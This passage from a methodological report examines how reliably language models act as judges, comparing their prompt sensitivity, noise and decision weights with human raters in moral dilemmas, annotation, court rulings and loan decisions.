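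Reducing one effect of how a question is presented may not reduce others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained to argue about moral questions. Reversing the options changed 14.3 percent of the model's verdicts on highly ambiguous dilemmas before this training and 6.6 percent after it. But the share of answers in which the model accepted the user's framing of a problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent.

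A change of format can also alter the weights. If the model gives need twice the weight of grades when it answers immediately, but grades twice the weight of need when it has to explain itself first, it has a different judgment policy for each format, and neither set of weights is noise. The foundation can check for this by fitting the weights separately for each format and comparing the two sets using the cosine, allowing for estimation error as it does when comparing two raters.

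### Surveys and cover letters

Researchers often give models questions from international opinion surveys and report which country's answers the models resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) tested how much these results depend on format. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all at temperature 0, and averaged three runs of each question.

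Their first test used 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the four answer options, and separately varied whether the model replied with a number or the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A model could therefore appear to move from one culture to another because the options began with "Not at all important" instead of "Very important".

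That yardstick suits claims about national cultures better than comparisons between a model and one person, because national averages leave out most of the variation among individuals. Two neighbours could differ by much more than 0.12, even if a shift of that size is large compared with the gap between two countries.

The second test was closer to the foundation's work. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs into contrasting pairs, such as one in an individualist tone and one in a collectivist tone, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then judged the letters side by side or separately, with or without giving reasons first, on scales of four, five or six points, and in the role of a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach.

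Asking for reasons had the largest effect, but its size varied widely by trait. It moved the average preference by 0.770 for letters that differed in long-term or short-term orientation and by only 0.015 for letters that differed in attitudes to hierarchy. The letters in each pair are meant to differ in one cultural trait, so the average preference between them is roughly the model's weight on that trait. A format that changes these weights by such different amounts changes the policy, and no single offset will correct for it.

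Not all of these conditions are clearly parallel forms. Khan and colleagues argue that the three roles should not lead to different views of a letter's quality, but a career coach might reasonably reward different things than a hiring manager would. They also cite evidence that people's judgments change when they compare two things side by side or have to justify themselves, so the foundation's staff might shift too.

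The length of the rating scale had smaller effects on the cover letters, at most 0.088, but it can matter more when quality is hard to define. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same material out of 5, 10 and 100. With the scores converted to a common range, the average intraclass correlation between scales was about 0.95 for the toxicity of statements but only 0.74 for the quality of open-ended answers. They used a temperature of 1 and did not repeat the scoring on any scale, so an unknown part of the disagreement between scales is ordinary occasion noise.

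#### The option to be indifferent

Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original experiment made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues had it compare every pair among 11 of the original countries, in both orders and three times each. With a four-point scale that had no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. With a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

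The finding therefore did not replicate once the model could express indifference, but the neutral answers don't show that the forced choices were random. If they had been, the countries' average scores would have differed only by chance. A model can rate two options as equal and still consistently favor one when it has to choose, as a person may always take the left-hand one of two identical cups. Khan and colleagues are right in their main point, that this shouldn't be called a deeply held value. But if the foundation has one scholarship left and makes the model choose between two equally good applicants, that tendency will decide who gets it.

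The two scales are not fully parallel because one lacks an answer that the other allows. The foundation should use the version that matches the decision the model will make, and also include a neutral option if it wants to know how much the choice affects the result.

### How consistent are people across parallel forms?

It is hard to say how much inconsistency is too much without comparing models with people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 150 people in the United States and 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, along with versions in which they had rephrased every item.

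Most models were about as consistent across the rephrased items as people were. The exceptions were mainly small models, and mainly on the racism questionnaire. So some of a model's apparent inconsistency is normal for any rater who answers a reworded question, either because the new wording slightly changes the meaning or because the rater is unsure.

Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. The share that stayed the same fell to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B on the racism questionnaire and to 0.19 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the sexism questionnaire. Jung and colleagues did not test people on this change, but they cite earlier research that found it has little or no effect on human answers. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon changed fewer answers, and most models kept at least three-quarters of theirs. Some of those changes may be occasion noise, because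 the models ran at their default temperatures.

If few of a model's answers stay the same when the order of the options is reversed, the model may be guessing or it may have a habit, and the direction of the changes shows which. On a question with five options, a model that guesses will match its earlier answer 20 percent of the time, and its answers will scatter over the whole scale. A model that always picks the first option will never match its earlier answer, because the reversal moves every answer to the opposite end of the scale.

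Even a questionnaire that passes such tests may not capture the policy a model follows at work. Jung and colleagues had models write reference letters and recommend neighbourhoods to people moving house. Models with lower sexism scores on the questionnaire tended to use more gender-stereotyped language in the letters, and the racism results were similarly reversed. They suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. The questionnaire and the practical tasks are too different to serve as parallel forms, so the foundation should reword the task it cares about.

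### When the new wording means something else

All of these tests count a changed answer as a fault, which is fair only if the meaning has stayed the same. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked instead for answers that stayed the same when they should have changed. They altered a few letters or words in 30 short moral scenarios in ways that greatly changed the meaning. People and models rated the scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

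| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves → before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Closes the elevator door on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

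GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed between the two versions in each pair, apparently because most of the words were the same. If these pairs had been wrongly treated as paraphrases in a parallel-forms test, the model would have scored very well.

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied that many of the altered scenarios, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, made little sense to people either. The researchers wrote 72 new variants that also changed the meaning but described intelligible situations, and collected ratings from 727 Americans. The ratings of four models, including GPT-5, correlated with the human averages at 0.97 to 0.98 for the original scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones. The models' typical error was only 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

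The models' error on Schröder and colleagues' scenarios rose by 1.08 points after the wording changed. When Dillion and colleagues adjusted for how confusing people found each scenario and how much their ratings varied, the increase fell to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs, the confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the full increase could remain after adjustment. Confusion also can't explain every failure, because some of the scenarios the models got wrong are easy to understand, such as shaving an old man or paying debts before feeding one's children.

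They also suggest changing what the prompt asks for. Researchers often ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the spread of its answers as a prediction of how much people disagree. Dillion and colleagues found that this generally worked badly. They got closer to the real spread of people's ratings by asking the model directly what proportion of people would choose each rating, or what the average and standard deviation would be. The best version of the prompt differed from model to model.

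These results suggest that some of the instability in earlier studies came from the questions. An ambiguous scenario has no settled human answer for a model to match, and variation in a model's repeated answers measures its own noise, which may not resemble disagreement among people. The results do not overturn the findings about option order and answer format, since Dillion and colleagues say they did not test changes of that kind.

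Closer agreement with people after a change of prompt may only mean that the model is answering a different question. Asked "What would our staff give this applicant?", a model may predict the staff member's scores very accurately. It may still weigh need and grades quite differently when the foundation asks for the model's own judgment with "What does this applicant deserve?"

### Errors that all point one way

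So far the disturbances have been in the prompt, but they may also be in the material the model judges, such as typing errors in an application. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* that random typos often cause mistakes that don't cancel out, even over a large number of files.

Ryu and colleagues used 3,822 short answers to questions designed to elicit stereotypes. In one question, two employees are working a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the writer is asked who lacked stamina. An answer can pick either named person or neither. Four models judged which it did, first from the clean text and then from versions with typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation. Ryu and colleagues count a verdict as "biased" if the model judged that the answer picked either person, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype.

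With typos in about 30 percent of the words, these were the changes:

| Judge | All verdicts that changed | Neutral → biased | Biased → neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

For Llama, the typos created 120 false alarms for every biased verdict they removed. Combining typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation raised its share of changed verdicts to 12.3 percent. The two models released in 2026 were much more robust, and GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced.

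Ryu and colleagues test these counts against an even split, but random guessing would not produce an even split, because two of the three possible answers pick a side. Given how often Llama called the clean texts neutral, random guesses on texts it could no longer follow would produce about two and a half false alarms for every miss. Gemma's ratio is close to that, but Llama's is far from it.

Ryu and colleagues propose that a judge can infer a side from a surviving fragment but has to take in the whole text to conclude that it favours nobody. This explanation is plausible but untested. They acknowledge that a judge might instead be matching misspelled names to the most similar option.

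Averaging would not remove the error. If the foundation ran Llama again on the same misspelled text, the typos would still be there, and at the settings Ryu and colleagues used, the verdict would be identical. Judging more texts wouldn't help either. The typos raised the share of texts that Llama called biased from about 45 to 51 percent, and a larger sample would only measure the 51 percent more precisely. When Ryu and colleagues corrupted the texts in four different random ways, using the combined noise, Llama's errors went mostly in the same direction each time, with between 253 and 288 false alarms and never more than four errors of the opposite kind.

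The foundation could estimate the error by judging clean and misspelled copies of the same texts, then subtract the difference. But one correction would not suit every subject, because the combined noise caused 102 false alarms on questions about religion and 39 on questions about gender, summed over the four judges. Correcting the spelling before the model reads the text, or using a more robust model, would address the cause of the error.

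*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) points out that a paraphrase usually favours neither option, so paraphrases alone cannot show whether a model is easier to push one way than the other. Testing for this requires pairs of cues that push in opposite directions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva included some in their study of Reddit posts, and one cue had the opposite of its intended effect. When they made the narrator say "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points.

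If typos consistently push an applicant's score in one direction, the model is in effect giving weight to spelling, regardless of the prompt's instructions about need and grades. Applicants who type carelessly or write in a second language would be at a disadvantage every year.

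## How much of the disagreement comes from the human side?

Comparisons between a model and a person usually treat the person's scores as fixed, as if the person would give the same file the same score every time. When researchers ask people the same questions more than once, the answers often change, especially on difficult moral questions.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five people. Participants rated whether the person should do it on a seven-point scale. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognize. On average, 49 percent of the ratings changed, typically by about two points, and 14 percent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

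Some participants may have changed their minds after thinking the dilemmas over, which would not be noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time after another week, and 241 people gave usable answers. A change made for a reason should last, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16 percent reported changing their mind after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. Most of the changes therefore look like occasion noise.

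The ratings from the first two rounds correlated at 0.66 on average. This figure compares people on one dilemma, so it shows whether those who approved most in one week also approved most in the next. It therefore differs from ρ, which compares one person's ratings across cases. If everybody strongly approved of one act and strongly disapproved of another, with small random changes from week to week, each person's ρ would be high but the correlation across people would be low.

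### Ten rounds of the same choice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions far more often. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed 52 people's choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

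Participants gave their own most common answer at least 99 percent of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three controversial pairs. The chance that two answers from the same person match is lower. For example, someone who chooses patient A 86 percent of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 24 percent of the time. Some participants were much steadier than others. After allowing for this, two answers from the same person to a controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time.

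People's inconsistency doesn't seem to come mainly from carelessness. On one controversial pair of patients, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. People also wavered more when their own fitted weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. A foundation should therefore expect its staff to be least consistent on borderline files, where a small difference from the model is enough to change the decision.

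*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

### Are the weights changing too?

Both kidney studies also tested whether people's weights changed, by fitting a separate model to each session's choices and comparing the models' predictions. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, logistic models fitted to two of the same person's sessions made the same prediction for 83 percent of all possible pairs, compared with 89 percent for simulated participants who applied one fixed rule perfectly. Boerstler and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

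The comparison can't show that people's weights changed between sessions, because the simulated participants never made mistakes. A real person with fixed weights and some occasion noise would also produce models that differed more between sessions than the simulated participants' models did.

The time between sessions provides better evidence. Independent noise reduces the agreement between two sessions by the same amount whether they are one day or ten days apart, whereas a gradual change in a person's weights reduces it more over longer gaps. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12). This suggests some people's weights drifted, though not by much over two weeks.

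They also report that the weights of the least stable participants shifted throughout the study. Their measure adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can only rise. Errors in estimating eight weights from 60 choices would make it rise even if a participant's true weights never changed.

Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been tired, or may have been working out what they think. The choices look the same either way, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

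### Annotators who label the same items again

Researchers who hire people to label data more often check whether annotators agree with each other (*reproducibility*) than whether each annotator would repeat their own labels (*stability*). *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) credits these terms to the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff and notes that retesting annotators takes time and money.

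*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how consistent annotators were with themselves and with each other. They compared pairs of responses on five-point scales for form, meaning and overall. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points. Ratings by different annotators correlated at 0.69 for form but 0.45 for meaning. The small average change suggests that annotators were fairly stable, but it can't be converted into ρ without knowing how widely the ratings varied. An average change of 0.33 could mean that a third of the ratings moved by a whole point and the rest stayed the same.

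A person may be consistent in one part of a task and not in another. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared an expert's repeated readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided each myth into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven causal functions. The divisions stayed in much the same places, but the labels changed in every myth. The changes followed a pattern, with the readings going through much the same functions but starting one step apart. Simply counting the changed labels would have made this shift look like noise. Because the result comes from only one reader, it shows that such a pattern is possible but not how common it is.

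### The ceiling on agreement

A person's noise limits how well any model can agree with them. If the model's noise is independent of the staff member's, only the stable parts of their scores can correlate. Those parts make up ρ_M of the variance in the model's scores and ρ_H of the variance in hers, so

r = r_stable · √(ρ_M·ρ_H)

where r_stable is the correlation between the two stable parts. It can't exceed 1, so r can't exceed √(ρ_M·ρ_H). For example, if her ρ is 0.78, the average that Zhu and colleagues found in policy-capturing studies, even a model with no noise and exactly her policy would have an agreement of only 0.88 with her.

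That ceiling is higher than the correlation between two sets of her own scores, which would be 0.78 because both sets contain her noise. A model can therefore predict her scores more accurately than she would repeat them, even if it has no insight that she lacks.

When no rater has judged the same case twice, R still gives a lower bound on the ceiling. Since ρ is at least R², a noiseless model with a rater's exact policy would agree with that rater at R or higher. For the 16 insurance managers in Roose and Doherty's study, these lower bounds ranged from 0.45 to 0.70.

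The R of 0.74 for the managers' averaged judgments suggests that the true ceilings were higher, because some of what the weights missed was policy rather than noise. Suppose each manager had an R of 0.60, all of them used the same weights, and everything the weights missed was independent noise. Averaging 16 managers' judgments would cut the noise variance to a sixteenth and raise R to about 0.95. R would still be about 0.91 if their fitted policies correlated at only 0.50 with each other. Errors in the estimated weights would lower these figures, but probably not to 0.74. So either the managers' weights had almost nothing in common, or many managers responded in the same way to something the weights missed. Independent lapses would not produce such a shared response, which is another reason to doubt Doherty and colleagues' use of 1 − R² as an estimate of occasion noise.

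### Correcting for unreliability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman rearranged the formula to estimate how well two sets of measurements would correlate without noise:

corrected agreement = r / √(ρ_M·ρ_H)

In cases A and B, where a model and a person agree to the same degree but for different reasons, the person's R is 0.70. If all the variation her weights don't explain is noise, her ρ is 0.49.

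| | ρ_M | ρ_H | Observed agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, if the model's unexplained variance is all noise | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.504 | 1.00 |
| Case A, if it is mostly uncaptured policy | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.504 | 0.74 |
| Case B | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.504 | 0.80 |

In the top and bottom rows, the corrected agreement equals G, because neither rater has any uncaptured policy. In the middle row, G is still 1.00, but the corrected agreement is only 0.74. The correction doesn't use a list of cues, so it can reveal that there is a stable difference the researcher failed to record, but not what that difference is.

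The correction is only as good as the estimates of ρ, and the most damaging mistake is to use the agreement between different people as ρ_H, because this counts real disagreement between them as noise. Suppose each staff member has a ρ of 0.78, but two of them correlate at only 0.40 because they have different priorities. The model has a ρ of 0.81 and an agreement of 0.504 with one of them. The right correction gives 0.504/√(0.81 × 0.78), or 0.63. Using 0.40 instead of 0.78 gives 0.89, which makes most of the stable difference between the model and that staff member seem to disappear.

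Indexes that mix annotators' agreement with themselves and their agreement with others would also distort the result. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that rates annotators by a weighted combination of the two. Such a score may help a researcher decide whose labels to trust, but it does not estimate ρ.

The timing of the retest matters too. If raters remember their earlier scores, ρ_H will be too high and the correction too small. A change of policy between the rounds makes ρ_H too low and the correction too large, and training between the rounds has a similar effect. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled the same texts before and after their main task, so any changes in their labels could reflect learning as well as noise.

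The repeated files should also be as difficult as the rest. The kidney participants were almost perfectly stable on the easy pairs, so a researcher who repeated only those would have greatly underestimated their noise on the controversial ones. The staff member also must not see the model's scores, because then her noise would not be independent of the model's.

Even a well-designed retest leaves a lot of uncertainty if it is small. With 25 repeated files, a ρ_H of 0.78 has a confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.90. For a model with a ρ of 0.81 and an agreement of 0.504, the corrected agreement could then be from 0.59 to 0.75, before allowing for error in the other two figures. Sampling error can even push the corrected agreement above 1.

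### One person's noise and differences between people

When a group of people is evenly divided, each person may be unsure, or there may be two camps with firm views. We can only tell which by asking each person the same question several times. On one of the controversial kidney pairs, participants chose patient A 53 percent of the time overall, but on average each participant picked their own usual patient 86 percent of the time. Two answers would differ about half the time if they came from different people, but about a fifth of the time if they came from the same person. Most of the split therefore came from stable differences between people.

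Boerstler and colleagues were surprised by how small these differences seemed when they compared fitted models. Models of different people agreed on 78 percent of pairs, only five percentage points less than models from two sessions of the same person. But they fitted each model to all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, and to only one session when comparing a person with themselves. The models of different people were therefore based on up to ten times as many choices and had less estimation error, so a like-for-like comparison would probably have shown a wider gap.

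Raters can disagree simply because they use different thresholds. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether stigma was present in 62 percent of items. In the next round, a newcomer joined two returning annotators, and agreement fell to 39 percent. The newcomer found stigma in 67 percent of the items, while the other two found it in 30 and 25 percent. This gap looks much more like a difference in strictness than random error, so discussing where to draw the line would probably help more than asking everyone to take more care.

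#### An average that describes nobody

An average of many people's scores can hide opposite policies. Suppose all the foundation's staff favour applicants in need but disagree about those who already hold another scholarship. Half treat the other scholarship as proof of talent and raise the score, while half lower the score because they think the money should go to someone else. Suppose also that the two cues are uncorrelated, and that the first group gives need a weight of 0.6 and the other scholarship 0.8, while the second group gives them 0.6 and −0.8. The average weight on the other scholarship is then zero, even though every staff member takes it into account.

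A model that bases its scores only on need will have a correlation of 1.00 with the staff average. Its correlation with each individual will be only 0.60, even if their scores contain no noise, because it leaves out something that every staff member considers important. The foundation should compare the model with each person separately and look for camps among the staff before averaging their scores.

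### When more than one answer is acceptable

Some disagreement that looks like noise comes from the question. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* explains that a task may have no single correct answer because its instructions are ambiguous (they give too little context) or vague (they use a poorly defined concept). A rater may then reasonably accept more than one answer to the same item, which is called *rating indeterminacy*.

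Suppose the foundation's staff member has to tick "yes" or "no" for whether an applicant has shown leadership, and one applicant has spent years running a household for three younger siblings. Nobody has decided whether leadership at home counts, so she thinks both answers are reasonable. If she ticks "yes" 60 percent of the time, two of her answers about this applicant will match only 52 percent of the time, even though her opinion of the applicant never changes.

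Forced choice can also make the foundation prefer the wrong model. A model that accepts both answers, as she does, but always ticks "no" when it has to pick one will agree with her 40 percent of the time. A model that accepts only "yes" will agree with her 60 percent of the time and look better, even though it doesn't share her view.

Repeating the question will not always reveal a rater's doubt. If she always ticks "yes" when unsure, her answers will be consistent and look like a firm opinion. The foundation could instead let raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. It could then distinguish a staff split between "yes" and "no" from one in which everyone accepts both, which forced choices alone might not show. Better still, the foundation could decide whether leadership at home counts.

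Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time while following the same policy. They add that the patients would not be indifferent to the outcome.

### Can a model replace one of the annotators?

People disagree, so a model might be good enough if it disagrees with them no more than they disagree with each other. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* They measured agreement in a group with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Then they replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and recalculated α, repeating the comparison on many random resamples of the items.

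He and colleagues used an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the data rule out a change in α larger than a set margin. They based the margin on the difference in α between two separate groups of people. With an ordinary significance test, a small study could easily find no difference.

| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
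| α with people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| α with GPT-4o mini replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| α with random answers replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for random answers | 0.505 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed the equivalence test on the film ratings but failed it on the political statements. He et al. attribute the failure to the difficulty of fact-checking and to the model's tendency to avoid the labels "true" and "false". But adding the model to the group didn't lower average agreement, and failing an equivalence test doesn't prove a difference. Random answers also failed on the political statements, but they came closer to passing than the model did.

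The test has little power to detect a bad annotator in a large group with little agreement. As He and colleagues show, the effect of replacing one person shrinks in proportion to the group's size. With 43 people and an α of 0.098, even random answers lowered α by only 0.008, well within the margin. The p-values are also questionable, because the test counts every resample as a new observation. A researcher can therefore lower them by running more resamples without collecting more ratings, and on the film data they did tend to fall as resamples increased.

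A better version of the test would still measure only agreement. In the foundation with two camps, the model that considers only need correlates at 0.60 with every staff member, while staff from opposite camps correlate at −0.28 with each other. Replacing a staff member with the model would usually raise the group's agreement, even though nobody on the staff considers only need.

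## What have comparisons of weights found in legal, lending and other practical decisions?

The foundation would have to compare weights as well as scores to discover that its model considers only need. Researchers have recently compared weights in court rulings, loans and disability assessments, and some have also checked whether models can report their own weights.

### Ten models and a human rights court

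The 1,000 rulings in Weller and Barkett's study concern Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. The court found a violation in half of them. The 45 cues cover matters such as delays, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models decided the cases from structured profiles, and Weller and Barkett calculated the cosine similarity between each model's weights and the court's.

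The weights of GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 were closest to the court's, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.84. Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4 and Minimax M2.7 had similarities between 0.59 and 0.75. The other four models (Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano) ranged from −0.21 to 0.08. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark scores predicted how close its weights were to the court's.

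Two unrelated lists of 45 weights will usually have a cosine between −0.3 and 0.3. The bottom four models therefore showed no detectable similarity to the court, but GPT-5.4-nano's negative cosine is only weak evidence that its priorities were opposite to the court's.

Models with weights closer to the court's also matched more of its rulings. Across ten models, each given three sets of instructions (30 points in all), the cosine similarity between the model's weights and the court's had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. The lens model equation predicts such a correlation when raters are about equally consistent, so this result supports the fitted weights but isn't a separate finding about the models.

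The court's own rulings were only moderately predictable. Weller and Barkett measure predictability with the *AUC*, which for the court is the probability that the fitted weights give a higher score to a randomly chosen violation than to a randomly chosen non-violation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The court's AUC was 0.71, which means that much of what decided these cases was either missing from the 45 cues or not captured by a weighted sum of them.

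#### Telling the models what the court does

The second set of instructions listed which cues the court had treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators. With these instructions, the cosine rose for eight of the ten models. GPT-5.4-nano went from −0.21 to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.63, while the models that already resembled the court hardly changed.

The third set showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Haiku improved by about as much as before. Grok, which had been one of the closest to the court, fell from 0.84 to about 0.50.

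The large gains could mean that GPT-5.4-nano switched from one steady policy to another, or that it had no steady policy before the guidance. A model that decides almost at random also has a cosine near zero, because its fitted weights are mostly error. Comparing the AUC of its decisions before and after the guidance would distinguish the two cases.

### Sympathy and precedent

Experiments can test a particular weight without the need to code hundreds of old cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as students in the same experiment had done, but sympathy influenced the judges.

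Noise can't easily explain this difference, since random lapses would help unsympathetic defendants as often as sympathetic ones. But the experiment had only about eight judges for each version, so we can learn little from it about how any individual judge weighs a case.

The same researchers report in *Silicon Formalism* (2026) that other leading models behaved like GPT-4o. They also describe a later experiment with a different case, in which judges again paid little attention to the law but weren't swayed by sympathy either. The weight judges give to sympathy may therefore depend on the kind of case, so a comparison based on one appeal shouldn't be generalized to all judging.

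### German loans

In their second study, Weller and Barkett had five models rate German loan applicants as good or bad risks from 20 cues, such as savings, employment and loan size. They analysed 600 cases, half of them good risks.

| Model | Cosine | Accuracy | AUC of the model's decisions | Applicants rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 52.5% | 0.93 | 5.5% |
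| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 48.3% | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 48.8% | 0.94 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 44.2% | 0.94 | 50.5% |

The models had similarly poor accuracy, but the last column shows that they failed in different ways. DeepSeek approved only 33 applicants, and its accuracy implies that 24 of them were good risks. Haiku approved 55, of whom 38 were good risks. Both models could tell good risks from bad to some extent. Their accuracy was close to 50 percent mainly because they rejected nearly everyone, and the cosine does not measure this kind of severity.

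#### Whose policy was it?

The ratings in the dataset Weller and Barkett use record whether borrowers complied with their loan contracts ("good") or not ("bad"), according to the documentation for a corrected version of the data, UCI's *South German Credit* (2019). The weights that predict these ratings therefore belong on the left side of the lens, where they show how well each cue predicts repayment. Weller and Barkett instead treat the ratings as the lender's decisions and the weights as the lender's policy, but the weights don't show what any loan officer considered important.

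The cues predicted the models' decisions with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94, but the ratings in the dataset with an AUC of only 0.78. Because those ratings record repayment rather than a lender's decisions, the lower AUC shows only that repayment is hard to predict from an application. It is not evidence that a lender was less consistent than the models.

#### Were the models consistent?

The models' high AUCs still suggest that they were following policies of their own. Weller and Barkett report no retest, so we can't tell how much of what the weights leave unexplained in each model's decisions is uncaptured policy and how much is occasion noise. GPT-5.4-nano approved about half the applicants and had an AUC of 0.94. Even in the worst case, where everything its weights left unexplained was noise, two runs would give the same answer about 80 percent of the time, assuming the noise followed a normal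 curve.

Predictions using the weights fitted to best predict repayment were right 71.5 percent of the time. A model with those weights and as much noise as GPT-5.4-nano would have been right about 68 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was right only 44 percent of the time, so noise explains very little of its poor performance. Much the same is true of Grok and GPT-5.4-mini.

Overlapping cues can't be the main explanation for these three models' low cosines. If the models had only relied on one cue in place of another, such as the size of a loan instead of the time allowed to repay it, their decisions would have matched repayment much more often. Overlapping cues could still explain the low cosines of DeepSeek and Haiku, whose few approvals were better than expected from their cosines. Weights fitted to 33 approvals are also very imprecise.

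The repayment weights are also uncertain because they come from only 600 loans. Estimation error might reduce a true cosine of 1 to 0.8 or 0.9, but not to zero.

A more serious problem is that the models may have received faulty descriptions of the applicants. Weller and Barkett cite the older version of the data, UCI's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), and UCI now warns that that version's coding information contains severe errors. A regression finds the same pattern whatever the categories are called, but a language model uses their names to interpret the data. If a label makes a poor credit history sound like a good one, a model that weighs credit history sensibly will favor the applicant and appear to have the wrong priorities. This could be why GPT-5.4-nano did worse than guessing.

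Weller and Barkett conclude that similarity of weights reliably correlates with accuracy in the court cases but not in the loan cases. In the loan study, the correlation between cosine and accuracy was 0.77 across all the instructions and 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. But among the five models in the table, which were given no guidance, the correlation is 0.95, and 0.98 without GPT-5.4-nano. Five models are too few to settle the matter, and all the loan cosines fall within a narrow range, which makes any relationship harder to see.

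#### Legitimate and protected cues

When the models were told which cues carried most weight in the data, they followed only part of the guidance. Weller and Barkett measured each cue's share of a model's overall weights and averaged it across the five models. The average share rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for the applicant's checking account, from 0.06 to 0.18 for the length of the loan, and from 0.08 to 0.16 for the size of the loan.

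Two other cues involve characteristics protected by anti-discrimination law. The applicant's foreign-worker status had a share of 0.13 in the repayment weights, but the guidance made four of the five models rely on it less. In Haiku's weights, its share dropped from 0.15 to 0.03. Personal status and sex had a share of 0.16 in the repayment weights, while their share in the models' weights stayed at about 0.08.

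Weller and Barkett suggest that the models resisted using protected cues, perhaps because of their safety training. That is plausible, but some of the drop would happen anyway, because a cue's share shrinks when other cues gain weight. The evidence about sex is even weaker. According to UCI, the variable uses the same code for single men and for women who aren't single, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it.

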